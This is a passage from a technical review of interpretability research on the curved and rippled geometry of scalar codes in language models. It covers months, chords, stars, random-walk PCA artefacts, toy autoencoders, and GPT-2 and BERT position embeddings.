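Karkada and colleagues attribute the recovery to the many other words that vary with the season. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. In their model, each word i has a characteristic time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is a hump that averages to zero. The co-occurrence of any two seasonal words then depends only on the gap between their characteristic times. The eigenvalues of the slow seasonal waves grow in proportion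 to the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely changes them.

To check this explanation, the researchers built vectors from a small table of only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again with the month-month entries set to zero, and the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months had no clear order. When they drew the non-month words from the 100 most seasonal ones, the error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of words used.

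The circle forms in an algorithm that does no month arithmetic, so this evidence favours text statistics as the explanation over a design for telling months apart. But it doesn't rule out a trade-off in a transformer, which may keep, sharpen or discard any slow waves it inherits from its training text, depending on what its later layers need.

### Chords and stars

Waves are the right components only when the symmetry is a shift along a line or around a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to any group, a set of operations, such as rotations, that can be combined and undone. If co-occurrence stays the same when the operations move all the words together, the vectors consist of functions from the group's irreducible representations, the smallest pieces into which its action splits. For shifts around a circle,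 these functions are sines and cosines.

They first repeated the month test on a 17-million-word Wikipedia sample. The average co-occurrence at each gap between months explained 87% of the variance in co-occurrence across pairs of months. The first four components matched the predicted circles with a cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled month labels.

The musical test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Moving all chords up or down, or swapping major and minor by inversion, leaves the co-occurrence table roughly unchanged, and a table with exactly this symmetry explains 82% of the variance in the real one. The predicted coordinates matched the embeddings with a cosine of 0.98 in the leading plane, and 0.94 and 0.80 in the next two. The leading plane arranges the chords in the circle of fifths, which musicians use to show which keys are closely related.

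Spherical harmonics are the counterparts of waves on a sphere. The three degree-one harmonics give a point's position on the sphere, and higher degrees add finer patterns, as ripples do on a curve. Storan and colleagues reanalyzed activations for 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter language model. Principal components 1 to 4 mostly followed degree one, with a distinction between stars and constellations mixed in, and components 5 to 8 followed degree two. Five of the seven models they examined had this ordering.

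They looked for the same pattern in 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence was significantly correlated with position in the sky. In these four, the degree-one prediction had a cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. Choosing books by a related measure makes a match more likely, so the result shows that some texts contain the pattern but not how common it is. The Wikipedia sample, over a hundred times larger, had almost no correlation between co-occurrence and position in the sky.

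### PCA finds waves in smooth data

Sinusoidal components can also appear when neither the text nor the model contains anything that oscillates. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analyze a walk in which each step adds a fresh random vector to the last position. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another. The inner product of two positions is then proportional to the number of steps they share. For a walk of n steps, the k-th principal component follows

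cos(πkt/n)

at step t, and holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

The first component makes half a cycle, so it rises or falls steadily. It explains 61% of the variance, and the next three explain 15%, 7% and 4%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and its projections closely followed the predicted Lissajous curves. The result doesn't depend on the distribution of the steps, as long as they average to zero and spread over many more dimensions than there are steps.

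The random walk passes several of the usual tests for a meaningful scalar code. It has a large monotone component and ripples at regular frequencies, and a linear readout from its first component alone explains 98.6% of the variance in the step number. But no process selected the walk for high resolution, few dimensions or easy readout.

This result is closely related to the co-occurrence theory. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyse a random walk that is pulled back towards the origin. Once the walk settles, the similarity between its positions decays exponentially with the number of steps between them, the same rule that Karkada and colleagues fitted to years. The variance of its components also has the same form, constant for slow waves and falling with the square of the frequency for fast ones. Weakening the pull until it vanishes gives the last row of the table above. So we can use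 the frequencies and heights of the waves in an open-ended curve to confirm that similarity falls exponentially, but not to establish why.

The same effect appears in other fields. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, shows that for physical systems whose laws are the same at every site of a grid, the principal components correspond to waves on the grid and their variances to the Fourier transform of the sampled states. In neuroscience, Shinn gave the name "phantom oscillations" to sinusoids that PCA produces from data that contain none. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics, lists their possible causes as noise, smoothness over time or space, and small shifts between observations. Each component typically has its own frequency, and the slower ones explain more variance. Dyer and Kording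 (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, warn that methods such as PCA optimize particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

### The comparison a ripple claim needs

Shuffling the labels, as Storan and colleagues do, is a weak check against phantom oscillations. It shows that the order of the values matters to the geometry, but it also destroys the smoothness that produces these oscillations. A random walk would score far better than its shuffled version. Their sky test has stronger support because it compares the activations with known positions on a sphere, but a smooth map of the sky with no preference for spherical harmonics might still produce those harmonics.

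A stricter comparison would use random codes that are as smooth as the real one. One would measure how similarity falls with distance in the real code, then generate random vectors with the same steady fall, number of values and scatter around each value. These artificial codes would go through the same averaging and PCA. A ripple would count as evidence for a special design only if its frequency, share of the variance or ringing lay outside the range found in the artificial codes.

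For character counts, part of this comparison can be done on paper. Six components hold 95% of the variance in Haiku's mean activations, and about 91% in a random walk of 150 steps. But averaging over prompts flattens fast waves, which raises the random walk's share to about 98% if the model's estimate of the count has a standard deviation of five characters. The measured 95% lies between these two figures, so the small number of dimensions is not by itself evidence that the model compressed the count or traded dimensions against resolution.

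Ringing is more informative, provided it appears in the similarities of the full vectors. For a random walk, the inner product of two centred positions falls steadily as they get farther apart and never rises again. Keeping only the walk's first few components produces hardly any rise, because the slow waves are much stronger than the others. The two faint bands that Gurnee and colleagues saw would be hard to get from such a walk. They would fit a flatter distribution of variance over the waves, as in the truncation argument, but a quantity that repeats in the text could also produce bands.

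Measuring how the distance between vectors grows over the first few counts, after subtracting the noise left in the averages, could also distinguish an exponential rule from a smooth curve such as a helix. Under an exponential rule, the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 whose values differ by d is 2(1 − exp(−d/σ)), which is close to 2d/σ for small d. The distance therefore grows as the square root of d, as in a random walk, and the path gets longer without limit as more values are inserted between the existing ones. On a smooth curve, the distance between nearby values is proportional to d, so the path length converges.

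A feature that smoothness cannot produce is even stronger evidence. *From Neurons to Neutrons* makes this argument about the embeddings of proton numbers in its networks. The first two components separate even from odd numbers and have a periodic structure, which noise would not be expected to create. An even-odd split is the fastest possible wave over whole numbers, whereas the first components of a smooth code are the slowest waves.

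### Whole numbers and base ten

Language models have this kind of fast wave for whole numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J, which are 50, 20 and 10 cycles over the numbers 0 to 99. If the similarity of two numbers fell exponentially with the distance between them, with a length scale of 25, a wave with period 2 would have about 0.14% of the variance of a wave with one cycle over that range, far too little to stand out. A random walk would give it even less.

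The resolution argument allows fast waves because extra frequencies lengthen the curve, but it gives no reason for periods based on ten. The best frequencies depend on the noise and the range of values, so 100 numbers on three circles might have 1, 3 and 7 turns, giving periods of 100, 33 and 14. The measured periods are not tied in this way to the length of the range, which was 360 numbers, but decimal notation readily explains them.

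Llama-3.1-8B uses decimal periods even when the problem has a natural cycle of twelve. Earlier work found that when the model is asked which month comes four months after June, it represents the sum with waves of periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Todd and colleagues built on this work by fine-tuning the model on month arithmetic. At layer 18, the activations then fit ideal circles better, with R² rising by 0.23 on average for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and by about 0.04 for other periods. So training on a task with a cycle of twelve sharpened the decimal waves instead of replacing them with a twelve-month wave.

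Such periods are compatible with translation symmetry, as long as similarity doesn't fall steadily with distance. If numbers that end in the same digit are unusually similar, similarity has an extra bump at every distance that is a multiple of ten. Its Fourier transform then has peaks at periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, which are equally strong if only an exact match of the last digit counts. Kantamneni and Tegmark's list of peaks doesn't include 3.3 or 2.5. The last digit, treated as an arbitrary label, is therefore probably not the only source of the peaks, and properties such as being even may contribute separately.

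The way a model splits numbers into tokens can have a similar effect. Gemma 2 2B reads each digit as a separate token, and Karkada and colleagues found that years with the same last one or two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar activations. This produced bright lines away from the diagonal in their similarity matrix. The lines look like the later rise in ringing, but they stay at separations of 10 and 100 whatever the range of years, whereas the bands from a truncated code move outwards as the range grows.

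## Simulations and autoencoders with a limited number of dimensions

Smooth text statistics can curve a code for numbers even when nothing limits its dimensions, so ripples in a language model's code don't show whether such a limit exists. In a simulation or a small network, researchers can set the number of dimensions themselves and see how the curve changes.

### Points that attract and repel on a sphere

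Gurnee and colleagues built a physical model with 100 points, one per value, on a sphere of radius 1 in 3 to 8 dimensions. Points with nearby values attract each other, and all other pairs repel. The points move under these forces, with friction, and the program puts them back on the sphere after every time step. The model contains no target for the similarities.

The repulsion falls off as 1/r², where r is the distance between two points, but grows more slowly once they are within 0.2 of each other. The attraction between immediate neighbours is 1/r. According to the printed formula, the attraction is half as strong for values two apart, zero for values three apart, and negative (a repulsion) beyond that. But in the run that Gurnee and colleagues describe, all six nearest values on each side attract, a width they chose to match the error of their probes. Anyone who repeats the simulation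 therefore has to choose between the formula and the description.

In the six-dimensional run, the points formed a rippled closed curve, and the table of their inner products showed two rings. Three equal circles with one, two and three turns would also fill six dimensions. On that curve, the similarity falls to −0.44 about 21 values away, rises to just above zero at 35 and falls to −0.33 on the far side, which gives one ring on each side of the diagonal. Two rings on each side would need a wave with at least five cycles, so the inferred frequencies depend on whether the two rings are counted in total or on each side.

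Gurnee and colleagues report that the curve bends and rings more when they add dimensions or narrow the zone of attraction. With many points and a relatively narrow zone, it approaches a space-filling curve. They call the ringing "optimal with respect to a simple physical model". That model is the force rule, which does not measure next-token loss or readout error.

### Where the simulation and the truncation account differ

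The two accounts give different curves in three dimensions. Truncation to three dimensions gives a flat circle. The simulation instead gives a curve like the seam of a baseball. A seam of this kind has the formula

(a cos t + b cos 3t, a sin t − b sin 3t, 2√(ab) sin 2t), with a + b = 1,

which keeps every point at distance 1 from the centre. With a = 0.75, it is 1.6 times as long as a great circle, and it fits waves of one, two and three cycles into three dimensions.

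The difference comes from the constant wave, which takes up one of the three dimensions in the truncated code. The target cosines are never negative, so their average is positive and the constant wave has the largest weight. Repulsion instead spreads the points around the centre of the sphere, which leaves the third dimension free for a ripple.

Gurnee and colleagues point out that the seam matches published three-dimensional PCA plots of colours by hue, dates of the year and years of the 20th century. But the word-count theory predicts a saddle with a similar shape for the months, so we can't conclude from the shape alone that repulsion and a shortage of dimensions produced it.

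If the points are spread around the centre so that their average lies exactly there, the cosines in each row of the table sum to zero. For example, if the 13 closest values, counting the value itself, have an average cosine of 0.8, the other 87 must average −0.12, however many dimensions there are. Any centred code with similar neighbours therefore has some negative similarities, so only the rise after the dip can be a sign of too few dimensions.

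The truncation account predicts that the ringing disappears with many dimensions. For 100 values and a bell-shaped target of width 6, the strongest wave left out has about a third of the largest weight at eight dimensions and about 1% at 15. The simulation covers only 3 to 8 dimensions, where both accounts predict ringing. Its reported trend towards more ringing in higher dimensions would contradict the truncation account only if it continued beyond about 15 dimensions.

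In the truncated code, one linear map can move every value one step along the curve, because it only has to rotate each pair of waves. Gurnee and colleagues note that the curves from the simulation generally don't allow this, although the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The seam doesn't allow it because shifting t turns part of sin 2t into cos 2t, which none of the three coordinates contains. A linear map can therefore slide the seam by a quarter of its length but not by one value. If a model needs to compare counts at an offset, the simulation leaves out a requirement that would change the best curve.

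The simulation can also stop at a local minimum instead of the best curve. Gurnee and colleagues usually escape by widening the zone of attraction and then narrowing it again. The problem is worse in three dimensions, where a typical curve on the sphere crosses itself. They recommend widening the zone until the points form a great circle before narrowing it, or finding the curve in four dimensions first. The final shape therefore depends partly on the route the simulation takes, even though the force rule stays the same.

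The main runs join the last value to the first, which avoids special behaviour at the ends. They therefore can't predict the size of the monotone component, and neither can the circular version of the truncation argument. Testing that component would require a distance rule for an interval, which the appendix gives.

### Learning a circle through a bottleneck

The simulation uses forces in place of a goal, while an autoencoder has a training loss. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers, in a layer called the bottleneck, and then reconstructs the input from them.

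In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Chris Olah and Josh Batson applied this idea to a continuous quantity. They placed many features around a circle and generated each input from a random angle θ and a random strength m. The feature at angle φ has the value m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if (φ − θ)/ℓ is between −π/2 and π/2, and zero otherwise. The length scale ℓ sets how many neighbouring features respond together. The decoder ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

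The length scale determines whether a ripple helps. At ℓ = 1, each feature responds to half the circle, and a plain circle in two dimensions reproduces every input exactly because the ReLU removes the negative half of the cosine wave. At ℓ = 2/3, each feature responds to a third of the circle, and two equal pairs of waves, with one and two cycles, reproduce the inputs to within 3% of m. The similarity between the features' weight vectors dips to −0.56 and returns to zero on the far side of the circle. The dip adds no error because the ReLU removes it, but it would count as an error under the squared-error target for cosines.

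Olah and Batson described an "emergent discretization", in which the network represents the circle with separate units, so a smooth curve was not their general result. They warned that the discretization may be an optimization failure at the smallest length scale, and they presented their results as extremely preliminary. Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless cite this note as the source of Olah's prediction about curve detectors.

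### Twelve features and up to twelve dimensions

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, systematically varied the bottleneck. Their data have 12 on-or-off features, such as whether a text mentions each month. To generate a sample, they pick a month, add a little noise to its angle, and switch on each feature with a probability that depends on its distance from the resulting angle. With their listed default settings, the probability is 95% for the chosen month, 62% for a month two places away and 0.1% for the opposite month. About four features are on in a typical sample.

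The encoder multiplies the 12 inputs by a matrix W to get m numbers, with m from 2 to 12. The decoder multiplies these by Wᵀ and adds a bias b. One version is linear and outputs WᵀWf + b for the input f, and the other applies a ReLU to this output. Both minimize the squared reconstruction error.

The best solution for the linear autoencoder is PCA, so WᵀW projects the input onto its top m principal components and weights them equally. With m = 4, the code keeps the waves with one and two cycles. The cosine between the weight vectors of two months is 0.68 at a distance of one month, 0 at two, −0.5 at three and four, and back to 0 at six. This matches the equal-weight case of the truncation argument, in which ringing is strong. Co-occurrence alone gives the faster waves less weight, so the autoencoder can ring even where the word-count theory predicts almost no rise.

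The activations in the same network don't ring, however. The average activation for a given angle is W times the average input at that angle, and in these inputs the two-cycle wave has only about a tenth of the variance of the one-cycle wave. The similarity between average activations therefore keeps falling until the opposite month. Probe or decoder weights are not interchangeable with mean activations when comparing curves from different models. But in Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found ringing in the mean activations as well as in the probe and feature vectors.

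The version with a ReLU learned the same circular arrangement for m below 6. From m = 6 to 10, it instead placed the features in opposite pairs, one at each end of an axis. At m = 12, each feature had its own perpendicular direction and the circular structure disappeared.

The change comes at half the number of features because, under the default settings, opposite months are almost never on together. They can therefore share an axis, and the ReLU removes the negative signal that one produces in the other's output. The table gives the share of the input variance that each code would leave unexplained. In the paired code, some months are not represented when m is below 6, and some have their own axis when m is above 6.

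| Dimensions | Circular code, linear decoder | Opposite pairs, ReLU decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 67% |
| 4 | 23% | 35% |
| 6 | 17% | 2% |
| 8 | 11% | 2% |
| 10 | 6% | 1% |

A ReLU can also improve the circular code, so the first column overstates that code's error in the ReLU autoencoder. The gap is still wide at six dimensions. The curve is the best code only while there are too few axes for the pairs. In both theories of the rippled curve, by contrast, extra dimensions add faster waves to the curve instead of replacing it.

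How often features are on together also matters. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested three pairs of correlated features in an autoencoder with a ReLU output. When each feature was on at most 5% of the time, all six kept separate directions. When each was on between 25% and 50% of the time, each pair collapsed onto its shared principal component. In the data of Prieto and colleagues, each feature is on about 36% of the time, which may help explain the PCA-like solution at small m. A set of 150 character counts would be at the other extreme if no two were ever on together and each was on less than 1% of the time. A smooth curve for such counts would need another reason for neighbouring values to be similar, such as uncertainty in the model's estimate.

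### From twelve features to Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues also trained the autoencoder on real text. Each input indicated which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. With a bottleneck of 1,000 dimensions, the weight vectors for the months formed a circle, and the third principal component undulated, forming a ripple. A linear decoder recovered the month features with an R² of 0.98. Principal components computed directly from the word counts also gave a circle, so the network preserved a pattern already in the data.

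The curves disappeared at different widths for different words. At small widths, both the months and the first ten Roman numerals were arranged in order. As the bottleneck widened, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another, while the numerals stayed in order. Prieto and colleagues attribute such differences to how frequent and how correlated the features are. The number of dimensions in the whole network therefore does not determine how many represent a particular quantity.

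Weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights, can favour a compact code even when more dimensions are available. If the weights project the input onto m principal components, their total squared length is m. Codes that use a ReLU to filter out unwanted signals need a vector of length about 1 for every feature. With 12 features in six dimensions, the total is therefore 6 for the projection and about 12 for the ReLU code. In the Wikipedia experiments, clusters of related words weakened at 800 dimensions and reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. A model trained with weight decay could therefore have a compact, curved code without running out of dimensions.

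### When a bottleneck does not produce a ripple

With a nonlinear decoder, limiting the dimensions can even remove ripples. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) tests this on about 1.6 turns of a helix, (sin 5x, cos 5x, x) with x between −1 and 1. An autoencoder with a linear encoder and a nonlinear decoder reconstructed the helix perfectly from a single number. The encoder only has to output x, and the decoder can calculate the sine and cosine from it.

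Linear decoders failed at the same task with one or two dimensions because their outputs always lie on a line or in a plane. The version with a linear encoder did worse with two dimensions than with one, while a fully nonlinear autoencoder did better. A wider bottleneck doesn't always improve training results, even when the narrower solution remains available.

The helix experiment adds no noise to the bottleneck, so one coordinate can store any number of values. With noise and a limit on vector length, the same code would make neighbouring values hard to tell apart, and the resolution argument for bending the curve would apply again. A limit on dimensions produces ripples only when combined with something else, such as noise, a linear decoder or a rule about which values should be similar.

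The task and starting weights can also lead a network to learn a low-dimensional code when its width allows more dimensions. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) trained networks to classify pairs of angles by combining two yes-or-no properties of the angles. A network with 100 hidden units and small initial weights learned the same low-dimensional projection as a network with only four hidden units. Networks in the "lazy" regime, where the hidden weights barely change during training, instead kept random, nearly perpendicular projections.

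Prieto and colleagues make a related distinction between features that mark the presence of something and features that hold a number. In one experiment, they gave a network the names of two US cities and trained it to predict the direction from one to the other. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities for the network to copy. The cities' embeddings still formed a map, from which a linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities left out of its training with an average R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the embedding directions for the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions.

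A character count is more like a city's longitude than a mention of January, because the model has to calculate with it. The autoencoders with 12 features may therefore be a poor model of counting, though they show clearly how a circle can form. The map experiment is no better as a test of ripples, because its embeddings had many more dimensions than they needed to represent two coordinates.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tests whether sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation with a few features from a large set, recover 48 synthetic shapes, including helices and circles. The researchers supply the curves, so the result can't show why a model would learn one. In a similar test, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) finds that sparse autoencoders cover a plain circle with dozens of features. A family of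 features with overlapping ranges, such as the ten Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts, can therefore come from a curve with no ripples.

The simulation and the trained networks show that ripples can arise when researchers impose both a shortage of dimensions and a suitable goal, but not that a language model has the same goal or shortage. A language model's residual stream has far more than six dimensions, but many quantities share them, so the number available for one count depends on what else the model stores. A small transformer trained on text with line breaks would be closer to a language model, because its loss would be next-token prediction and researchers could vary its width while keeping the text the same.

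## Ripples in learned position embeddings

Some language models learn a separate vector for each token position. Unlike the autoencoders, these models learn by predicting the next token, and training determines how many dimensions the position vectors occupy. These vectors are easier to measure than a model's representation of a character count.

### One trained vector per position

Attention does not depend on the order of the tokens, except for a mask that in models such as GPT-2 stops each token from attending to later ones. Models therefore need another source of positional information. GPT-2 keeps a table with one row per position and adds row i to the embedding of the token at position i:

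h(i) = e(xᵢ) + pᵢ,

where e(xᵢ) is the token's embedding and pᵢ is the row. In GPT-2 small, the table has 1,024 rows and 768 columns.

The rows of a learned position embedding matrix are the scalar code itself. Researchers can read them directly instead of averaging activations, which could flatten fast ripples, and the model always looks up the correct position. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) points out that nothing in this design constrains the difference between neighbouring rows. Any smoothness or ripple must therefore come from training.

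Most current models have no learned table of position embeddings. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, note that LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek use rotary embeddings, which rotate vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on position. Results on learned tables are therefore evidence about an older design.

The word-count theory doesn't apply directly to positions, just as it doesn't to character counts, but a related argument might. According to *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026), when the positional statistics of the text vary smoothly, sine and cosine vectors are the best solution of multidimensional scaling, a method that places points so that their distances match a given table. This would produce waves even without a shortage of dimensions, but it describes an ideal encoding, which training may not find.

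Both trade-off accounts assume that similarity depends only on the distance between two values. Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested this by computing the inner products of all pairs of position vectors in several models. The closer these products came to depending only on distance, the better the model generally performed. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) reports similar behaviour in GPT-2 and suggests that training favours computations that ignore absolute position because grammar is much the same anywhere in a document.

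### The helix in GPT-2

In GPT-2 small, the first three principal components hold about 90% of the variance of the position vectors. Yedidia plotted the vectors in those three dimensions in 2023, and they form a helix. The plot omits position 0, which is always an outlier. Of nine GPT-2 models plotted this way, four from OpenAI and five trained by Stanford, eight show a clear helix. The exception is GPT-2 XL, the largest, whose curve is only slightly helical.

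Stanford's helices have more loops than OpenAI's, and less of their variance lies in three dimensions. All nine models have 1,024 positions and the same basic architecture, so the number of loops also depends on the training data or some detail of training. A theory that predicts the ripple frequency from only the range of values and the number of dimensions would not account for this difference.

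The first hundred or so positions in OpenAI's models lie partly outside the three-dimensional space that holds the rest, and they are spaced further apart. Leaving them out raises the share of the variance that three components capture. Under the resolution argument, more common values get more of the curve, but if every training sequence has the full 1,024 tokens, all positions are equally common. The wider spacing would then need another explanation, possibly that position affects the loss more when there is little preceding text to use.

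*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) averages activations over many texts at each of 512 positions. Before the first layer of GPT-2 small, each average is essentially the position vector plus a constant. After subtracting the overall mean, the paper reports a stable rank of 2.05 for these averages. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance of the largest component, so that component holds roughly 49% of the variance over these positions.

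The largest component holds 49% of the variance over the first 512 positions, and no direction can hold more, so the monotone share there is at most 49%. The resolution argument's helix, with two turns over the full range and half its variance on the axis, would have 54% in its largest component over the first half of the range. A circle with one turn per 512 positions would have 50%, and a random walk 61%. The measured value doesn't distinguish the helix from the circle. It also doesn't show how much of the curve rises steadily, because the largest component may itself oscillate.

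The share of variance in the first three components is more useful. It is 83% for a random walk and lower for a code whose similarity falls off exponentially. GPT-2's share is 90%, so its similarity curve is smoother at short distances than either. The similarity between its full vectors also oscillates, as *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (Wang and Chen, 2020) found in the cosines between all pairs of positions. A steady exponential fall-off can't produce this either. GPT-2 therefore passes two of the checks meant to rule out smoothness alone as the explanation, though a code with a smooth, oscillating similarity would also pass them without being optimal for anything.

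Song and Zhong also split the table of cosines into waves. The slowest wave accounted for 39.4% of the squared coefficients, the three slowest for 95.4% and the ten slowest for 99.7%. If their count leaves out the constant wave, which centring should mostly remove, the three slowest make half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles over 512 positions. A circle with one turn would have 26% of its squared coefficients in the slowest wave and 98% in the three slowest, and a circle with one and a half turns would have none in the slowest. GPT-2 small's position embeddings therefore make about one turn per 512 positions, or perhaps slightly less, and about two turns over the whole range if the pace stays the same.

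To compare positions, each attention head first multiplies the vectors by a learned matrix. The slow waves persist after this step, and the three slowest accounted for 96.5% of the result.

Estimates of the dimensionality vary with the threshold. Three principal components hold 90% of the variance, but counting the components above the noise level gives 15. A separate analysis used the table's singular values, which measure how strongly it extends in each direction, and found that about 30 directions capture it very well. There is no sharp limit at three dimensions that would force the curve to bend. The strongest patterns across positions are close to sine waves, as PCA would give for any smooth code.

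Wang and Chen fitted a linear regression that predicts position from these vectors. They used 512 positions, and the average error on those left out of the fit was 1.03 positions. With 768 coefficients and only about 410 training positions, such a regression can fit its training data exactly and can use very weak directions. Its accuracy shows that positions between the fitted ones are easy to interpolate, but it doesn't show how large the monotone component is.

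A much smaller model also learned a helix. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* describes a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The inner products between its position embeddings fall with distance and then oscillate, so the ripple doesn't require depth or feed-forward layers.

Position 1,023, the last one, lies near the centre of the plot of this model's first two components, away from the helix. This is probably because its vector received no updates from the data, since no later token attends to the last position and, if the training text ends there, no prediction made from it counts towards the loss. The trained neighbours lie on a smooth curve, so this exception supports the idea that the curve comes from the loss and not from how the table was initialised.

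### Vector length and shared space

The trade-off theories limit the length of the vectors, and the attraction-and-repulsion simulation holds it constant. In *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, Gibson (2025) plotted the lengths for GPT-2 small, medium and large and found only moderate variation after the first 100 tokens. In the two-layer model, the lengths also start high, fall and then stay nearly constant.

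Gibson offers a reason that has nothing to do with telling positions apart. The model rescales the sum e(xᵢ) + pᵢ before the first attention step. Token and position vectors are nearly perpendicular (the largest cosine between them is 0.15), so the length of the sum is close to

√(|e(xᵢ)|² + |pᵢ|²).

A constant |pᵢ| prevents the same token from entering attention with different strengths at different places in the text.

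Constant length would rule out a helix with a straight axis centred on the origin. With half its variance on the axis, such a helix has vectors twice as long at its ends as in the middle. A helix could still have vectors of nearly constant length if the whole curve were offset from the origin or its loops narrowed towards the ends. An offset of twice the vectors' typical distance from the curve's centre would reduce the difference in length from 100% to about 15%. The resolution argument depends on that distance from the centre, which Gibson's measurements don't show because they were taken from the origin.

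Position vectors mostly use the directions in which token embeddings vary least. They concentrate on about 40 of the 768 coordinates, so positions nearly have a set of their own. The weights of the first feed-forward layer respond strongly to the main token directions and hardly at all to the main position directions. The number of dimensions available for positions therefore depends on how many directions the token embeddings leave mostly free, and the model's full width is only an upper limit.

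### How much resolution GPT-2 uses

If the curve exists to separate neighbouring positions, replacing each block of neighbouring position vectors with the block's average should hurt performance. But on a prompt that asks GPT-2 small to copy strings, blocks of 5, 10 or 20 positions leave the output nearly unchanged, and performance starts to break down at blocks of about 50 to 100. With the smaller blocks, the model still gives the correct next word a probability of about 99%, even when the prompt swaps the order of the two words to copy.

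Averaging also removes fast ripples. A wave whose period equals the block length averages to exactly zero, and shorter waves mostly disappear. A table that relied on waves with periods of 5 to 20 tokens would lose them in this test. The curves that Campello and colleagues simulated, with up to 198 turns, would lose their fastest wave if stretched over 1,024 positions. GPT-2's slow ripple has a period of around 500 tokens, so averaging over 10 tokens moves each vector by at most a few degrees along it.

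The model gets its finer information about order from the attention mask. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so early attention heads that spread their attention widely write a positional signal into the residual stream even if neighbouring rows of the table are identical. A prompt that repeats one token 1,024 times isolates this signal, because differences between activations can then only come from position. By layer 2, the signal forms a second helix that lies in nearly the same three dimensions as the first, at angles of 8 to 10 degrees, but has a different shape.

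Several heads in layers 1 to 3 use this second code to attend to the previous token. Their scores rise along the curve, so later tokens score higher. The mask removes the tokens after the current one, and the heads lower the score of any token that matches the current one, which leaves the previous token with the highest score. Averaging the second code in blocks of 10 badly disrupts a layer-2 head of this type but barely affects a layer-4 head that draws on the earlier heads' output.

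The scores only need to rise near each position. On a helix, the direction in which they rise turns along the curve, and a linear map of the current position's vector can supply that direction. A straight line would also work, with one direction for all positions, so the need to find the previous token doesn't explain why GPT-2's code is curved.

These results roughly quantify the resolution argument. In the earlier calculation, a helix with two turns was best at a noise level of 0.2 per coordinate, relative to the typical vector length. Rescaled to 1,024 positions, its error would be about 29 positions, which is finer than the blocks of 50 to 100 positions at which GPT-2 begins to fail. About two turns would therefore fit a model that needs only a coarse position from its table. But the curve could have this shape even if the noise level isn't 0.2, and the test used copying prompts, which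 may depend less on absolute position than other text does. Measuring next-token loss on ordinary text at each block size would give a better estimate of the resolution the model needs.

### The same dimensions under other training

BERT, a Google model from 2018, also has a learned table with 768 dimensions, but for 512 positions. Unlike GPT-2, it fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Wang and Chen found that each position's vector resembles those of nearby positions, with no pattern at longer distances. RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, had a few additional patterns among nearby positions but no periodic ones.

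| Position vectors | Average error of a linear readout, in positions | Wrong order for a pair of positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| Fixed sine and cosine vectors | 0.0 | 5.08% |

BERT's stable rank in Song and Zhong's table is 9.19, so its largest component holds only about 11% of the variance. BERT's code is closer than GPT-2's to the truncation argument's target, in which only neighbours are similar. BERT has enough dimensions to match that target without ringing. But GPT-2 has the same width and only twice as many positions, so a shortage of dimensions is a weak explanation for its helix. The two models' training objectives differ more. Wang and Chen suggest that a model with text on both sides can predict well by attending to nearby tokens and needs precise positions less.

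The similarities between BERT's position vectors also have a visible break at position 128, because Google trained it on sequences of 128 tokens before extending them to 512. To see what else makes BERT's vectors differ from RoBERTa's, Wang and Chen trained a simplified RoBERTa with batches of 256 sequences, whereas RoBERTa's batches reached 8,192. The simplified model's vectors looked like BERT's without the break. Wang and Chen infer that large batches give clearer position vectors, although they also shortened the sequences.

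Wennberg and Henter compared two versions of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. The second version trained for longer, and the inner products of its position embeddings depended more strictly on distance. It also scored better on language tasks. A curve measured in a briefly trained model may therefore look less regular than it would after more training.

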